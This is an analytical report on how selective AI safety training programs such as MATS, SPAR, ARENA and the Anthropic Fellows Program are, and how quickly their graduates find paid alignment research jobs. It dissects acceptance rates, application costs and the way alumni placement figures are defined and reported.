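# How quickly graduates of AI safety training programs find paid alignment research jobs

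## What are these programs, and what counts as a paid research role?

Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and on testing whether they do. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay for much of it. Nonprofits like METR, government institutes like the UK AI Security Institute, universities and philanthropic grants pay for the rest.

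Newcomers mostly reach this work through short training programs, and some attend several in a row. The programs progress roughly from a free 30-hour online course to a four-month fellowship with an AI company, but nobody has to start with the introductory courses. MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) requires no earlier AI safety experience, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, and Anthropic doesn't require its fellows to have a PhD or published papers.

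### The ladder

Many people begin with an introductory course. In BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, participants do two or three hours of reading and writing before each session, then meet about eight peers and a facilitator on Zoom. Topics include interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network), evaluations of what a model can do, and methods for controlling a model that people don't fully trust. Afterwards, participants can apply for a "project sprint" to produce a first small piece of work.

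The next step up is a part-time project with the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs beginners with experienced researchers. Projects need only 5 to 20 hours a week, so a mentee can keep a job or finish a degree. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects and required no research experience. Mentors and mentees work as volunteers, according to *Mentor*, a 2025 call for supervisors. Mentees can present their results at an online Demo Day that staff of safety organisations attend, and most projects lead to a paper or preprint that mentees co-author, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*.

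ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London for about 30 people who can already program. They work through exercises in pairs, build and train a transformer (the type of network used in today's language models), and then study reinforcement learning and model evaluations. In the last week they do a small research project.

A fellowship is a fixed-term research program, usually full-time, with a mentor and a stipend. At MATS, each fellow has an individual project, meets their mentor for at least an hour a week, and presents the work at a closing symposium. At LASR Labs, in London, participants work in teams of three or four. The teams spend a week assessing possible projects and twelve weeks writing a paper.

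Some companies that build frontier AI models run their own fellowships and may hire the fellows afterwards. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas and the fellows choose among them. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic tells applicants that it does not guarantee full-time offers. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar program in April, but its first round runs until February 5, 2027, so it has no graduates yet.

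| Program | Length | Pay | What a participant leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, introductory course | 30 hours over 6 days or 6 weeks, online | None; the course is free | An overview of the field, and contacts |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months part-time, remote | None | A research project, often a co-authored paper |
| ARENA, autumn 2026 | 4–5 weeks, in person | No stipend; travel, housing and food | Engineering skills and a one-week project |
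| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks at 40 hours a week | $19,200, plus housing, travel and weekday meals | An independent research project and a mentor who knows the work |
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | 13 weeks full-time | £11,000, plus food and travel | A team paper |
| Anthropic Fellows, mid-2026 cohorts | 4 months at 40 hours a week | $3,850 a week, about $67,000 in all | A public output, usually a paper |

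### A stipend is not a job

A paid research role is a salaried job whose main work is technical AI safety research or research engineering. Fellowship stipends do not qualify, even when they are as large as Anthropic's, which is equivalent to about $200,000 a year. When Anthropic launched its fellowship program, it specified that fellows would not officially be its employees. MATS tells fellows to regard the stipend as a private grant for independent research and for taking part in an educational seminar. Fellowships also end after a few months, and fellows then have to compete for their next position.

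The extension phase makes it harder to decide who counts as having a paid research role. After the twelve weeks, MATS fellows can apply for another six to twelve months of funded research, and about 80% of those who apply get it. The extension pays $7,680 a month and typically begins about two weeks after the main program ends, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. MATS estimates that roughly 75% of all fellows continue, and that the extension makes up about 60% of the total time people spend as fellows. So three months after a typical cohort finishes its twelve weeks, most of its members are doing paid safety research, but no employer has hired them. Whether to count this as a success depends on the question being asked, because the extension is certainly research but doesn't show whether anyone will pay the fellow a salary when it ends.

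Graduates end up in several other situations that resemble a job from a distance:

- Independent research on a grant. The researcher has no employer, and the income lasts as long as the grant.
- Another fellowship. ARENA lists places at MATS and LASR Labs among the things its alumni go on to. For a bootcamp that is a fair measure of success, but the person is still in training.
- A PhD, which may be entirely about AI safety and keeps the person out of the job market for years.
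- Founding an organisation. MATS alumni co-founded Apollo Research and Timaeus, two research organisations. Founders may pay themselves from the first month or not at all for a while, and if things go well they create jobs for other graduates.

Published totals often combine paid research jobs with other outcomes. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS led with a single percentage that added people "working/interning" on alignment to people doing alignment research independently, though it listed the two parts just below. LASR Labs gives one percentage for alumni who have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and the employers it names include Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, where the job may not be research. A program that wants more people working on AI safety has good reason to count all of them, but a reader who wants to know the chance of getting a salaried research job needs separate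 figures.

### What a placement rate has to specify

A placement rate is the share of a particular group of graduates who are in a particular kind of work on a particular date, and the percentage is nearly meaningless unless all three are stated.

American colleges have the same problem, and the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) wrote a standard to deal with it. NACE's *Frequently Asked Questions* rejects the term "placement rate" as a misnomer, because it suggests that somebody "places" graduates in jobs. NACE asks colleges to publish two figures side by side, which NACE's *First-Destination Survey Standards and Protocols* defines roughly as follows:

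*Knowledge rate* = graduates whose situation the college knows ÷ all graduates

*Career outcomes rate* = graduates in work, service or further study ÷ (those same graduates + graduates still looking)

The second formula leaves out graduates the college has lost track of and those who are not looking for anything. NACE therefore considers it uninterpretable without the first, and sets colleges a target of knowing what happened to at least 65% of a class. But NACE defines success generously, counting part-time work, freelancing, fellowships and further study, so a MATS fellow would count as a positive outcome on the first day of the extension.

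AI safety programs have no common standard for measuring outcomes. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 of them for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and found that only two publish a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims. None of the 17 had chosen its outcome measures before a cohort began.

To see how much room this leaves, suppose 100 people finish a fellowship on the same day, and the organisers try to find out a year later what they are doing.

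| Situation after one year | Graduates |
|---|---|
| Salaried technical safety research | 45 |
| Extension phase | 8 |
| Independent research on a grant | 7 |
| Another fellowship | 4 |
| PhD on a safety topic | 4 |
| Founded a safety organisation | 2 |
| Job outside AI safety | 7 |
| Still looking | 5 |
| No reply | 18 |

If only salaried research jobs count, the placement rate is 45%. If every kind of safety work counts, it is 70%, or 70 of the 100 graduates. Dividing those 70 by the 82 graduates who replied gives 85%. All three figures are correct, and the organisers could use any of them in a recruitment post as the share of graduates "working in AI safety". NACE's formula would give 94%, because it also counts the seven people with jobs elsewhere.

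The 45% figure assumes that none of the 18 people who did not reply has a research salary, which is too pessimistic. The true share is between 45% and 63%. The 85% figure holds for the whole cohort only if about 15 of those 18 are also doing safety work. That seems optimistic, since people who left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

### Recent graduates and the date of the count

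The date matters because hiring takes time. Suppose that in the invented fellowship 20 of every 100 graduates have a research salary after three months and 45 have one after a year. The organisers then double the intake, and pool the old cohort of 100, a year out, with a new cohort of 200 who finished three months ago. Among these 300 alumni, 45 + 40 = 85 have research salaries, so the rate has dropped from 45% to 28%. Graduates are finding jobs as quickly as before, but the average graduate has had less time to find one.

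Real programs have grown much faster than that. Anthropic planned a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, starting in March 2025, and the program had passed 200 fellows by autumn 2026. Even the earliest fellows had finished only about a year before then.

One remedy is to leave out recent graduates. In its recruitment post for winter 2027, MATS counts only alumni "who graduated before 2026", so everyone counted had had more than seven months to find work by the time applications opened in August. This is sensible, but those alumni looked for work in earlier years, when the job market may have been easier or harder, so the figure is less useful for planning. MATS also doesn't say whether a fellow "graduates" after the twelve weeks or after the extension, and the two dates can be a year apart. A better remedy would be to report each cohort's outcomes at the same point, say twelve months after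 the main program, so that readers can compare cohorts.

MATS and LASR Labs also word their job figures differently. MATS counts alumni who *are* working in the field, so its share falls when people leave. LASR Labs counts alumni who *have gone on* to work in it, which could still include someone who left a safety job after six months.

### Two clocks

Time to first role is the number of months until a person's first paid research role, and it also depends on when counting starts. Program organisers naturally count from the end of the program, but someone deciding whether to leave a career will want to count from the first serious step, such as the first application.

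The difference is large, as the programs' own calendars show. An imaginary newcomer applies to SPAR by the deadline of January 14, 2026, and works on a project there from February to May. The newcomer applies to ARENA by July 12 and to MATS by September 6, attends ARENA in October and November, and attends MATS from January 19 to April 10, 2027. If a research job follows in mid-June, the time to first role is two months measured from the end of MATS and seventeen measured from the first application. Of the 64 weeks between that application and the end of MATS, the newcomer spends only about 30 in any program and the rest waiting for decisions and start dates. The newcomer is also lucky to get into every program at the first attempt, since these programs turn most applicants away, and skips the MATS extension, which would have delayed a salary by another six to twelve months.

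Thomas-Walters suggests a third starting point, the day of the admission decision, and would check whether the person is working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. Outsiders can check this without a survey. The MATS winter 2027 cohort received its offers in November 2026, so its eighteen months end in May 2028, a few weeks after even a twelve-month extension would end.

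## How hard is it to get into a program?

Well-known full-time fellowships accept roughly one applicant in twenty, and some accept fewer than one in thirty. Part-time programs such as SPAR are easier to get into. Much of what outsiders can learn about selection comes from MATS, which has published unusually detailed admissions figures.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

In May, MATS (2026) compiled 31 analyses of its own selection process, which list no author. Several of the written summaries contradict the tables beside them, so it is safer to rely on the tables.

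For its summer 2026 round, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. Before that, each stream (one or more mentors with a shared research agenda) reviewed its own applicants. Under the new system, applicants first filled in a form about their background and motivation and picked broad tracks, such as empirical research or theory. A language model screened out the roughly one in ten who clearly fell short.

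A language model then scored everyone else against written rubrics. In the empirical track, which three quarters of applicants chose, the formula was:

*Score* = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical mark came from machine-learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. MATS did not require relevant experience, but it multiplied the research mark by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. If an interpretability researcher and a particle physicist both got 4 for everything, and the physicist's experience counted as distant, the interpretability researcher would score 4 and the physicist 3.2 before any mentor had read either application.

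The highest scorers then applied to particular streams. Mentors invited some of them to a work test or an interview, and ranked those they wanted. The counts come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
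| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

According to the accompanying description, about 600 people reached the mentors, which probably counts only the empirical track (638 in the table). The other 63 people whom mentors ranked went on a waiting list, so mentors had picked one and a half times as many people as MATS could offer places to.

Applicants to the empirical track did slightly better than average, with 107 offers for 1,683 applicants, or 6.4%. The rate was 5.2% for theory and 3.8% for policy and strategy. These groups overlap because applicants could choose several tracks.

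The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda selects fellows separately. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) planned to admit about 32 of his applicants to a five-week online trial, and then about 8 of them to the full program.

MATS used a language model to score applications, but applicants may not use one to write them unless a form or test explicitly allows it. MATS monitors for unauthorized use and may disqualify applicants for it.

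### Has MATS become harder to enter?

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 5.7% in summer 2026. Ryan Kidd, who co-founded MATS and now runs it, put the acceptance rate at about 15% in an undated forum comment.

Recent rounds are harder to compare. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* provides the application counts used here, and each rate is the number of places divided by the number of applications.

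| Cohort | Completed applications | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 77 | 8.8% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 6.7% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | at least 117 | at least 9.0% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 126 | 5.7% |

The 77 places come from MATS's post on mentor selection, and the 98 from MATS's *Summer 2025*. The two later figures are offers rather than places. The 117 offers in MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* cover only the 924 applicants with a coding-test score, so the total may be higher. The summer 2026 count includes seven people twice, so it is seven higher than in the previous table.

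Both winter rounds were easier to enter than both summer rounds, but two of each is too few to establish a pattern. The summer 2026 count in the last row seems to include everyone who sent in the first form, even those removed by the first screen, so it can't be compared directly with the summer 2025 rate of about 7%, which covers only people who completed every stage. Among everyone who sent in the first form in summer 2025, the rate was 4.3%. That implies about 2,300 forms, slightly more than MATS received a year later. Counted that way, the acceptance rate rose to between 5% and 6% in summer 2026. MATS became much more selective after 2022, but these figures don't show it becoming more selective since 2025.

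In the comments under Pivotal Research's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a Pivotal staff member made a rough guess that acceptance rates across the field had held steady for about two years, because places had grown as fast as interest. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

Admission can get harder even at a steady acceptance rate if the applicants improve, and MATS's applicants did improve in formal qualifications. From summer 2024 to winter 2026, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%, while the share with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification fell from 44% to 35%. MATS claims the reverse in its summary. That claim may be based on the summer 2026 column, where the doctoral share drops to 8%, but the shares in that column add up to only 75%, so a quarter of the applicants are missing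 from it.

The number of places also depends on how selective MATS is about mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS planned for 80. Advisers rated the would-be mentors, and MATS generally took those with an average of at least 7 out of 10. If MATS had given every would-be mentor the fellows they asked for, it would have had places for one in four fellowship applicants.

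### Other programs

Pivotal Research typically accepts around 3% of applicants, and puts the range for similar programs at 1–5%. Weronika Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3%, though the data were unpublished when the post appeared. Żurek also found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so low acceptance rates don't always mean that a program is full. Reviewers may leave places empty when too few applicants meet a minimum standard. Programs may also fall short for practical reasons. In winter 2024–25, MATS was three short of its planned 80 because it couldn't bring in enough additional mentors and fellows.

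An applicant who blogs as yeedrag gives second-hand figures for two more programs. SPAR accepted around 18% of applicants in autumn 2025, with large differences between projects. The blogger believes that about 20% of applicants to ERA, a paid in-person fellowship, reached the second round, 3% reached the final round and 1% received an offer.

Anthropic reports how many people have been fellows but not how many applied. There seem to be no public acceptance rates for ARENA, LASR Labs or Astra, the fellowship run by the research centre Constellation in Berkeley.

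SPAR accepts 18% of applicants and Pivotal accepts 3%, but a given person's chances may not differ sixfold, because SPAR is for beginners and probably attracts different applicants. Nobody has published how the same people fare at both.

### What selection can predict

MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows on skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from the applications accounted for 8% of the variation in these ratings in winter 2024–25, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. The summary says under 25%, which is wrong for two of the three cohorts. But the higher percentages may overstate how well applications predict the ratings. Each calculation covered only 55 to 67 fellows, and with so few people, a statistical model that combines several pieces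 of information will match some of the ratings by chance.

The coding test was worse at predicting mentors' ratings of fellows. MATS used a standard CodeSignal test in the same three cohorts. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score 70–78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But among fellows, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). MATS takes this as significant evidence against scoring applicants on the test.

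That conclusion may be too strong, because mentors rate only the people who got in. Someone with a mediocre test score usually needed another strength to get in, such as a good publication record, so the test can look useless among fellows even if it would separate good from bad researchers in the whole pool. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* has the same problem. It found that MATS's application score didn't predict how 87 late-stage applicants did on a separate take-home test, but those applicants had already passed the earlier filters and resembled one another.

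The mentors' ratings are also a rough measure of performance, so no application form could predict them perfectly. According to MATS, a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation across the four categories, which suggests that mentors mostly decide whether a fellow is good and then score each category to match.

Selection seems to work best as a coarse filter. Mentors almost never ranked the lowest-scoring applicants they saw. Across cohorts, reviewers' judgements of an applicant's publication record were the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later publications. But MATS describes fine distinctions within the top fifth as "largely guesswork". Żurek says selection is also noisy because reviewers who face thousands of applications can't spend long on each. A narrow rejection is therefore weak evidence about someone's ability. Kidd has made the same point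 about MATS, saying that many of the applicants it rejects are "very proficient researchers or engineers".

### What an application costs

The first application form is usually quick to complete. MATS estimates that its form takes one to two hours. Pivotal has shortened its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. It then asks shortlisted candidates to complete a short video interview, a work task and a personal interview.

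The later stages take most of the time. The blogger yeedrag spent 22 hours on MATS, 13 of them on questions from particular streams, and got no offer. Astra took 17.5 hours, SPAR 9 and ERA 3.5, and all three made offers. In total the blogger spent about 60 hours on seven programs. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, another applicant recorded 31 hours for the summer 2024 round. That person had twelve interview invitations and five acceptances, both unusual numbers, and had to fit nine interviews into one week. Both applicants reached the later stages, so most people probably spend much less time per program.

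Pivotal has published a simple model for deciding whether to apply:

*Expected value* = *p* × (stipend and benefits + intangible value − value of the alternative) + value of information − cost of applying

Here *p* is the chance of getting in, and the intangible value covers benefits such as contacts, mentorship and doing good. In one of Pivotal Research's examples, a professional has a 10% chance, values an hour at £60 and would give up £16,000 of other income. The fellowship is worth £7,500 in money and £10,000 in intangible benefits, which is £1,500 more than the income given up. Adding £10 for the information gained and subtracting £180 for three hours of work gives 0.10 × £1,500 + £10 − £180 = −£20, so applying is a slight loss. If the application takes two hours, applying gains £40. A student with a 2% chance comes out £180 ahead, mainly because they would give up only £3,000.

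The calculation shows how much a long application form matters, but applicants can't rely on it alone to decide whether to apply, because the result depends heavily on the intangible value, a number they have to make up. A commenter on Pivotal's post pointed out that many people already submit as many applications as they have energy for, so an hour spent on a 3% chance takes time away from applications with better odds.

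### Why several 5% chances are not independent

Admission decisions at different programs are not independent, because the same strengths and weaknesses go into every application. Applicants reuse their CV and references, and yeedrag mostly pasted polished answers from the MATS form into the others. Astra accepts the coding score and references that an applicant has already supplied for MATS. Someone who applies to five programs, each with a 5% acceptance rate, therefore can't assume a 23% chance of at least one offer, since that calculation (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23) requires the decisions to be independent.

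The commenter on Pivotal's post expected a small group of applicants to have a good chance and most to have almost none. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of applicants have a 41% chance at each program and the other 90% have a 1% chance, so the average is still 5%. After five applications, 93% of the strong group would have at least one offer, but only 5% of the rest would. Overall, 14% of applicants would have an offer, compared with 23% if everyone had a 5% chance at each program.

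Real programs differ more than the ones in this example. Żurek notes that MATS and Astra may look similar but can have different admission criteria, so a profile that suits one may not suit the other. yeedrag's results are consistent with this. Applying to several programs raises the odds, but by less than the simple multiplication gives, and it may hardly help an applicant who is far below the admission standard.

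If applicants never changed, a rejection would also be evidence of a lower chance on the next attempt. In the invented example, people who have been rejected once have an average chance of only 3.5% the second time, because stronger applicants were more likely to get in the first time.

At MATS, by contrast, returning applicants did better than first-timers. About 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of them and 6.2% of first-timers. If ranked applicants from both groups had the same two-in-three chance of an offer, about 10% of returning applicants and about 4% of first-timers got one.

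MATS attributes most of this gap to the early stages, but returning applicants also had a clear advantage in the later ones. About half of them reached the empirical mentors, compared with just under a third of first-timers. Of those who got that far, mentors ranked 26% of the returning applicants and 15% of the first-timers.

Repeat applicants' higher acceptance rate doesn't show that trying again more than doubles a person's chances. Some people learn a lot between rounds, or learn how to fill in the form, but others give up after a rejection, and those who return may mostly be people who came close the first time. MATS can't tell these explanations apart because its application form asked only whether someone had applied before, not when or how far they got. Rejection letters don't help distinguish them either. Almost all the letters in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*,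 a review covering about 20 organisations, advise people to reapply, and many organisations send the same letter to applicants who barely missed a place and those who were never close.

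## How many MATS graduates find safety work, and how soon?

MATS reports on its current home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It has not published the share with a salaried research job a year after the program, or how many months alumni took to find one. The closest figures are from 2024. In a survey that year, 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment. In a smaller follow-up, at most three of 18 alumni had a job at an established organisation about five months after their extension phase.

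### The 2024 alumni survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed its first four cohorts, who took part between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. About 35 of them (49%) were "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and about 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently. The headline figure of 78% combines these two groups.

These situations are very different because independent researchers usually depend on grants. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd agreed with a critic that new researchers shouldn't feel pushed to write highly competitive grant applications so early. He wanted some of them to have funding for one or two years instead of six months at a time. One survey respondent had spent years applying for safety jobs and found short-term grants too stressful.

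The 49% includes interns as well as people in salaried jobs, and it may include doctoral students and people in other training programs. MATS published descriptions of some graduates' current work, including a first-year graduate student at Oxford continuing research from MATS, a participant in AI Safety Camp (another training program) and a co-founder of a for-profit safety company. It didn't say which category each of them had chosen. So 49% is best read as an upper limit on the share of respondents who had a salaried safety job.

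The other 54% of alumni did not reply. If 72 people are 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them are missing. The true share with a job or internship in alignment must lie between two extremes:

*Lowest possible share* = employed respondents ÷ all alumni = 35 ÷ 157 ≈ 22%

*Highest possible share* = (employed respondents + non-respondents) ÷ all alumni = (35 + 85) ÷ 157 ≈ 76%

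The lower figure assumes that none of the missing alumni had such work, and the upper figure assumes that all of them did. The gap equals the share of people who didn't reply, so only a higher response rate can narrow it. The same calculation gives 36% to 90% for the broader measure that includes independent researchers.

A share between about 35% and 49% seems more reasonable than either extreme. It would be 49% if the missing alumni were as successful as the respondents, and about 35% if they were half as likely to have a job or internship in alignment. They may have been less successful, since people who have left a field tend to ignore surveys about it. But that is a guess about 85 people, some of whom may have been too busy with a new job to answer.

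About 39 respondents (54%) had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. If all 39 gave details, that is 25 people, or 35% of all respondents.

This 64% covers only respondents who got past the first stage of an application, so it isn't an alumnus's overall chance of getting a job. Employers usually reject the most people at that first stage. The other 46% of respondents include both people who were rejected early and people who never applied, perhaps because they had gone back to a PhD or started an organisation, and MATS didn't separate the two groups. The 64% also isn't a success rate per application, since a person could have tried many employers before getting an offer.

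The survey is even weaker as a measure of speed, because MATS reported all four cohorts together and gave no hiring dates. When the alumni replied, the most recent cohort had been out of the main program for less than a year and the earliest for about two years. However, 39% of respondents said that job recommendations would be useful to them, even though MATS had held a career fair during each of its past four programs.

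### How the extension phase delays the job search

Since that survey, the extension phase has become longer and more common. In spring 2024 it lasted four months, and fellows had to find their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS now funds it, and it can last a year.

| Main program | Length of extension | Who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 4 months | 36 of the 50 who applied |
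| Summer 2025 | 6 months | 75 of all 98 fellows |
| Summer 2026, as advertised | 6–12 months | About 75% of all fellows |

MATS (2026) chooses which fellows continue after the main program based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work for the program's two milestones, usually a research plan and a poster. Being accepted to continue is much easier than getting into MATS, as roughly four in five applicants succeed. Fellows who continue are expected to work with considerable independence.

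The autumn 2026 program ran from September 28 to December 4, according to MATS's *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026). A fellow who begins a six-month extension two weeks later has funding until mid-June 2027, or until mid-December 2027 if the extension lasts a full year. With a full-year extension, the fellow may not need a salary until a year after the main program, and has little reason to take the first job on offer before then.

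If MATS counts the extension as working in AI safety, the placement rate will look high until the extension ends. If MATS instead measures the job search from the end of the extension, the search may look short, because many fellows will have started applying months earlier, while they still had funding.

The extra months may well make fellows easier to hire. After the spring 2024 extension, about 75% of participants had finished and published their research in some form, and about 57% had a peer-reviewed paper. Many told MATS that the extension was often the only part of the program in which they produced work outsiders could readily judge. They had only just begun to make progress by the end of the main program, which then lasted ten weeks.

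It is unclear whether this leads to a job sooner. Comparing fellows who continue with fellows who leave wouldn't settle the question, since some leave with a job offer and others leave because MATS rejected their application to continue.

### Five months after the 2024 extension

MATS's best evidence on timing comes from a follow-up of the same spring 2024 group. The extension ended on July 25, and 18 of the 36 participants answered questions about their situation in early December. By then, the extension had been over for four and a half months and the main program for at least eight.

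MATS reported that 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. The remaining 17% had not found employment. Broken down by type of work, the picture is less encouraging:

| Situation in early December 2024 | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| Job at a technical safety organisation | 6% | 1 |
| Gaining skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
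| No employment | 17% | 3 |
| Not listed | 17% | 3 |

Going by the percentages, 11 people were in independent research, PhDs or the one job. That is 61% of 18, so they may be the people MATS counted as working full-time on safety. If so, only one of the 11 had a salaried job at a safety organisation.

Elsewhere in the retrospective, MATS says about 17%, or three people, found work at "established orgs". The two figures are compatible if some of those organisations don't work on safety. For instance, MATS mentions one person who joined a frontier AI company in a technical role outside safety. Either way, between one and three of the 18 had the kind of job most of them wanted.

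The sample is tiny, and data is missing for half of the 36 participants. If exactly one respondent had a safety job, the share for the whole group could be anywhere from 3% to 53%. If three did, it could be from 8% to 58%. Even 58% is well below the 83% who were doing at least some safety work in MATS's summary.

MATS had also asked participants about their plans towards the end of the extension, and 16 replied. Almost all wanted to join an existing organisation, about 43% as their first choice and 56% as their second. Some of the roles they had in mind were in general engineering or in making AI models more capable. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier AI company and then did so, although several had tried. It found one clear case of someone who had aimed to join a safety organisation and did. Two people whose first choice was academia started or continued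 a PhD.

Some alumni did independent research to keep working while they looked for a permanent job. This makes independent research hard to count as either a success or a failure. MATS does not separate alumni who chose it freely, perhaps because they had a good research idea and a year's grant, from any who did it because every employer had turned them down.

Participants' worries suggest why the search was slow. At least 60% were concerned about their technical readiness or lack of experience, and pointed to top companies that ask for three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering. Between 30% and 50% were concerned about visas or location, since there were few openings outside the San Francisco Bay Area. MATS blamed a shortage of positions relative to the number of interested researchers, weak backup plans and, in some cases, insufficient skills. It called the unemployment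 among its alumni a partial failure of its process for preparing people to leave, and proposed regular career coaching.

These results probably understate how quickly MATS fellows as a whole found work. Fellows who got a job straight after the main program didn't need an extension, so they aren't in the follow-up. The 2024 survey did include such people, and its respondents had also had up to two years to find work. Later fellows may also have had more help with their search, if MATS carried out its coaching plans. Still, the follow-up provides the only published MATS figure that shows what a defined group was doing at a known time after finishing, and it gives little support for expecting a salaried safety job within a few months.

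### Where the 80% figure comes from

In autumn 2025, while recruiting for its ninth cohort, MATS announced that 80% of alumni "who graduated before 2025" were working on AI safety or security. MATS has repeated the figure several times since, but the group it refers to has changed.

| Date | Share in the field | Group | Total participants to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 80% | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Over 450 |
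| About December 2025 | About 80% | Alumni | 446 |
| January 2026 | About 80% | Alumni | Over 500 |
| Summer 2026 | 80% | Alumni | Over 527 |
| August 2026 or later | 75% | Alumni | 631 |

MATS has not published a method for any of these figures. They most likely come from a database that it began building around the time of the 2024 survey. MATS told a reader that the survey data were incomplete and that it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, which was usually public information. It promised to share the results.

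If the 80% does come from that research, it has a big advantage over a survey, because MATS can look up people who never answer its emails. But public profiles go out of date, and a profile that says "independent AI safety researcher" doesn't show whether the person has any income. Someone also has to decide which jobs count as safety work, and knowing the employer isn't always enough. In the 2024 survey, one person at Anthropic described their work as "Alignment and pretraining" and ticked the box for AI capabilities work, which makes models more powerful.

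For the autumn 2025 claim, MATS specified that the alumni working in the field included more than 200 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and other organisations. Its first six cohorts had roughly 300 members, counting the 157 covered by the 2024 survey, at least 50 from winter 2023–24 and, according to Kidd, 90 from summer 2024. So about two thirds of pre-2025 graduates may have been working at an organisation, well above the 49% of survey respondents who had a job or internship in 2024.

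This is encouraging, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because by autumn 2025 the early cohorts had had more than a year longer to find work. Several of the employers that MATS names on its home page, such as RAND and Coefficient Giving, also hire for policy or grantmaking, so some of the 200 may not be researchers. Still, the two-thirds share at organisations suggests that most MATS alumni do move beyond grants and further training.

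The later versions of the claim are harder to support. By about December, MATS had dropped the words "who graduated before 2025" but kept the 80% figure. If about 300 of the 446 participants came from the first six cohorts, about 150 were in the two 2025 cohorts. Of those, 75 were entering the six-month extension when MATS made its original claim. For 80% to hold across all alumni, about 120 of the 150 would already have to be working in the field. That is plausible only if MATS counted people in the extension. Otherwise, it may have reused the old figure for a larger group.

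The same problem makes the drop to 75% hard to interpret. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, an earlier version of the home page from summer 2026, gives the 80% figure and a total of 527 researchers, while the current page gives a total of 631. If MATS applied each percentage to the whole total, the number of people in the field rose from about 422 to about 473, or by 51, while the number of participants rose by 104. Many of those 104 were probably in the summer 2026 cohort and had just finished the program or were still in it.

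The drop may therefore reflect only the number of recent participants. MATS may also have gone months without updating the 80% figure, or more of its older alumni may have left the field. We can't tell from the figures alone which explanation is right. They also don't show that a fellow who finished in summer 2026 has a 75% chance of a research job, and the figure for older alumni doesn't show how long it would take to find one.

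### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies, and included the results in the admissions review it compiled in May 2026. MATS gives no response rate, but if it wrote to all of the roughly 450 people who had taken part by the time of the survey, about 27% replied, compared with 46% in 2024.

MATS warns that alumni chose whether to take part, that those who did were mostly engaged and successful, and that their answers are best treated as an upper bound on the program's impact. About 73% of alumni are missing from the data, so the calculation used for the 2024 survey would give a range about 73 percentage points wide for any outcome.

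According to the written summary, between 50% and something over 80% of respondents in each cohort worked at a non-profit or for-profit AI safety organisation. In the table above the summary, the share is never below 83%. That table covers 106 respondents, and combining its rows by main program, with each extension added to the program it followed, gives the following:

| Most recent program | Respondents | Published since MATS | Received funding since MATS | Listed at an AI safety organisation |
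|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 or winter 2023–24 | 20 | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 74% | 65% | 100% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% | 30% | 93% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 21% | 97% |

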